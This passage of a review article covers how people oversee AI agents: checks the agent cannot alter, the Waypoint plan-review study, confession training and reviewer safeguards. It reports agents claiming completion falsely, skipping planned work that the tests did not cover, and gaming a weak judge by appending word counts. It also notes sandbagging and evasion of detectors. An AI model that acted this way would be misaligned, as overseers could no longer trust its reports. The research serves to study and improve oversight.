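The sessions came from public software projects, so results may differ inside companies. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

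### Checks that the agent does not control

Some claims cannot be verified from an agent's records, such as whether a customer's refund arrived. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes using a separate check that the agent cannot alter to determine when a task is complete, regardless of whether the agent says it has finished.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) takes a similar position and describes a model that submitted work in every trial but, according to an external check, solved only 44% of the tasks. Jarmak also argues that a review has to be able to stop the work. Even an excellent report changes nothing if the shop's software goes out on Friday whatever the reviewer decides.

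An outside check can be wrong too. *Bounded Loops* notes that somebody still has to measure how often it accepts failed work.

### Agreeing on a plan first

Overseers can also set out what they expect before the agent starts, so they can compare the result with it. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write. One spent under five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

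Their system, Waypoint, has the agent write a plan that covers:

- what the task includes and excludes, and which sources the agent could not reach
- its assumptions, each with evidence, a planned check or a warning that it has neither
- its important decisions, with the alternatives it rejected
- tests for each phase, marked as something the agent can run or something a person must judge

Code-level detail stays hidden until the reader opens it. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a test, and the agent revises the plan. The agent starts work only after the developer accepts a version of the plan, and it attaches evidence to each test it completes.

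Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the plan mode built into Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about required behavior | 7 | 15 |
| Trust in the planning tool (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.81 |
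| Willingness to let the agent proceed (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Developers asked for more tests, and the agents did more of what they had agreed to do. In the built-in mode, most of the requests that agents ignored were for planned tests, final checks or work in small steps. The comparison is rough because the two groups of requests differed in size and kind.

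All 32 results passed the researchers' tests of the required behavior, so the study does not show that Waypoint produced better software. Passing also did not mean the work was complete. One agent in the built-in mode passed every test after leaving out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app, which the tests did not cover.

Developers trusted Waypoint more, but did not score significantly higher on a short quiz about the code and the plan. The study had no deliberately flawed plans, so it cannot show whether Waypoint helps people reject bad ones. The developers' greater trust may have been justified, since the agents followed Waypoint plans more closely, but the developers gave their ratings before the agents had started.

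Waypoint's completion records also come from the agent that did the work. The agents marked 161 of the 210 tests in the 16 plans as complete and left the other 49 for a person to judge. Felder and colleagues want such records to separate the agent's account from an independent check.

### Recording a decision not to act

Dow and Gorton's clients could not tell a manager who was "actively doing nothing" from one who had not bothered to search. An AI agent can keep a record of the difference. In an invented example, a trading agent pays fees that a price rise of 4.8% would just cover, and writes:

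> At 09:00, the agent compared four coins using prices from the last minute. It required an expected rise above 4.8%, but the highest estimate was 1.2%, so it made no trade. The next check is at 10:00.

The owner learns what the agent examined, what would have made it act, and when it will look again. The required rise is also recorded before the outcome is known, so the agent cannot adjust it later to justify the decision.

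An agent should report that something doesn't exist only if its search could have found it. tianpan.co's *No Results Is Not Absence* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives the example of a customer who asks whether a refund is pending. The agent should say no only if it searched the authoritative records, had permission to see refunds, and used data recent enough to include a new request. Otherwise, it may have missed a pending refund.

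Agents may also need help to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept using a source after judging its results useless. When they knew their action limit, doubling it from eight to 16 roughly doubled their searches of the failing source, but they succeeded no more often. Even with a running count of useless results, they did not stop because the results were useless. Two of the models did act on their judgment when they had a backup source, switching to it at the first useless result.

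An agent can write a convincing explanation for not acting without having searched, so each explanation should link to the queries in the trace. The trading agents Barton and colleagues studied made millions of decisions, and no owner would read an explanation for each decision not to trade. A daily total with a few randomly chosen explanations would be more practical.

### Training models to confess

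OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report their own conduct more accurately. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a *confession*, that lists what it was supposed to do, whether it complied and what it was unsure about. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the main answer.

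The agent in the earlier grading example averaged 0.8 points when it claimed to have finished and 0.5 when it reported honestly. With a confession, it keeps the 0.8 and earns more points by admitting what it did. The false claim may therefore stay in the main report, and somebody has to read the confession to learn that it is false.

The grader of the confession can make mistakes too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will usually still be the model's better strategy. Even if a lie would fool the grader half the time, the model does better by telling the truth as long as the grader accepts an honest admission more than half the time. Admissions should be easier to verify because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

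They tested this by training a model with a weak AI judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to add "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers, but the model's confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate until they were almost always right.

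In follow-up tests on other kinds of misbehavior, training made the model more likely to state that it had broken an instruction, where before it had often been unsure. The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, in which the trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not state that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

Barak and colleagues found that models' confessions are more likely to miss a failure when the model was confused than when it broke a rule on purpose. This matters for long tasks with subagents, because a main agent that wrongly believes its subagents read every file doesn't know there is a failure to confess. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but not mention a problem nobody asked about. These results concern the accuracy of confessions, not how overseers use them.

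### Measures on the reviewer's side

Reviewers still need to stay alert when they read a better report. Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and ensure that whoever checks an agent's work does not benefit from approving it. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with rechecking long runs of approvals.

A long run of approvals is more suspicious when less of the work deserves approval. If 97% of requests deserve it, a careful reviewer will approve 20 in a row 54% of the time. If only 70% do, that should happen less than once in a thousand. A run of approvals is therefore a poor sign of careless review for routine commands, but a much better one for difficult code changes.

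Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output. Suppose a company plants ten. A reviewer who normally catches 95% of errors has a 9% chance of missing two or more, while one who catches half has a 99% chance. This directly measures how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct work. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and somebody needs to remove them afterwards.

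Another proposal is to have reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the agent's. This kind of cognitive forcing helped in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The shop's reviewer can't judge 40 files in advance but could spend two minutes listing the riskiest parts of the software. If refunds are on that list, the reviewer will notice that the agent never opened the refund files.

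These measures have drawbacks. A new reviewer may not know the project, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking review times and approval rates is workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know that a company measures their time may leave a report open without reading it. The proposals draw on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on people who oversee agents.

### Short summaries and lost skills

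A short summary can hide errors that a full trace would reveal. In the fruit fly study that Passi and Singh observed, a summary of the outcome and coverage could have been entirely true and still left out that the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. Reports therefore also need to state any choices that change the method, and somebody should compare a random sample of reports with the full traces. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to focus on claims that determine what a team accepts, releases or builds on.

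Even with a good report, the reader has to be able to judge the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but think they are not enough, because people need skills to evaluate explanations and may lose those skills as they rely on agents. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the shop, a reviewer who has not written a security test for years may be unable to tell whether the agent's three tests reproduce the problems.
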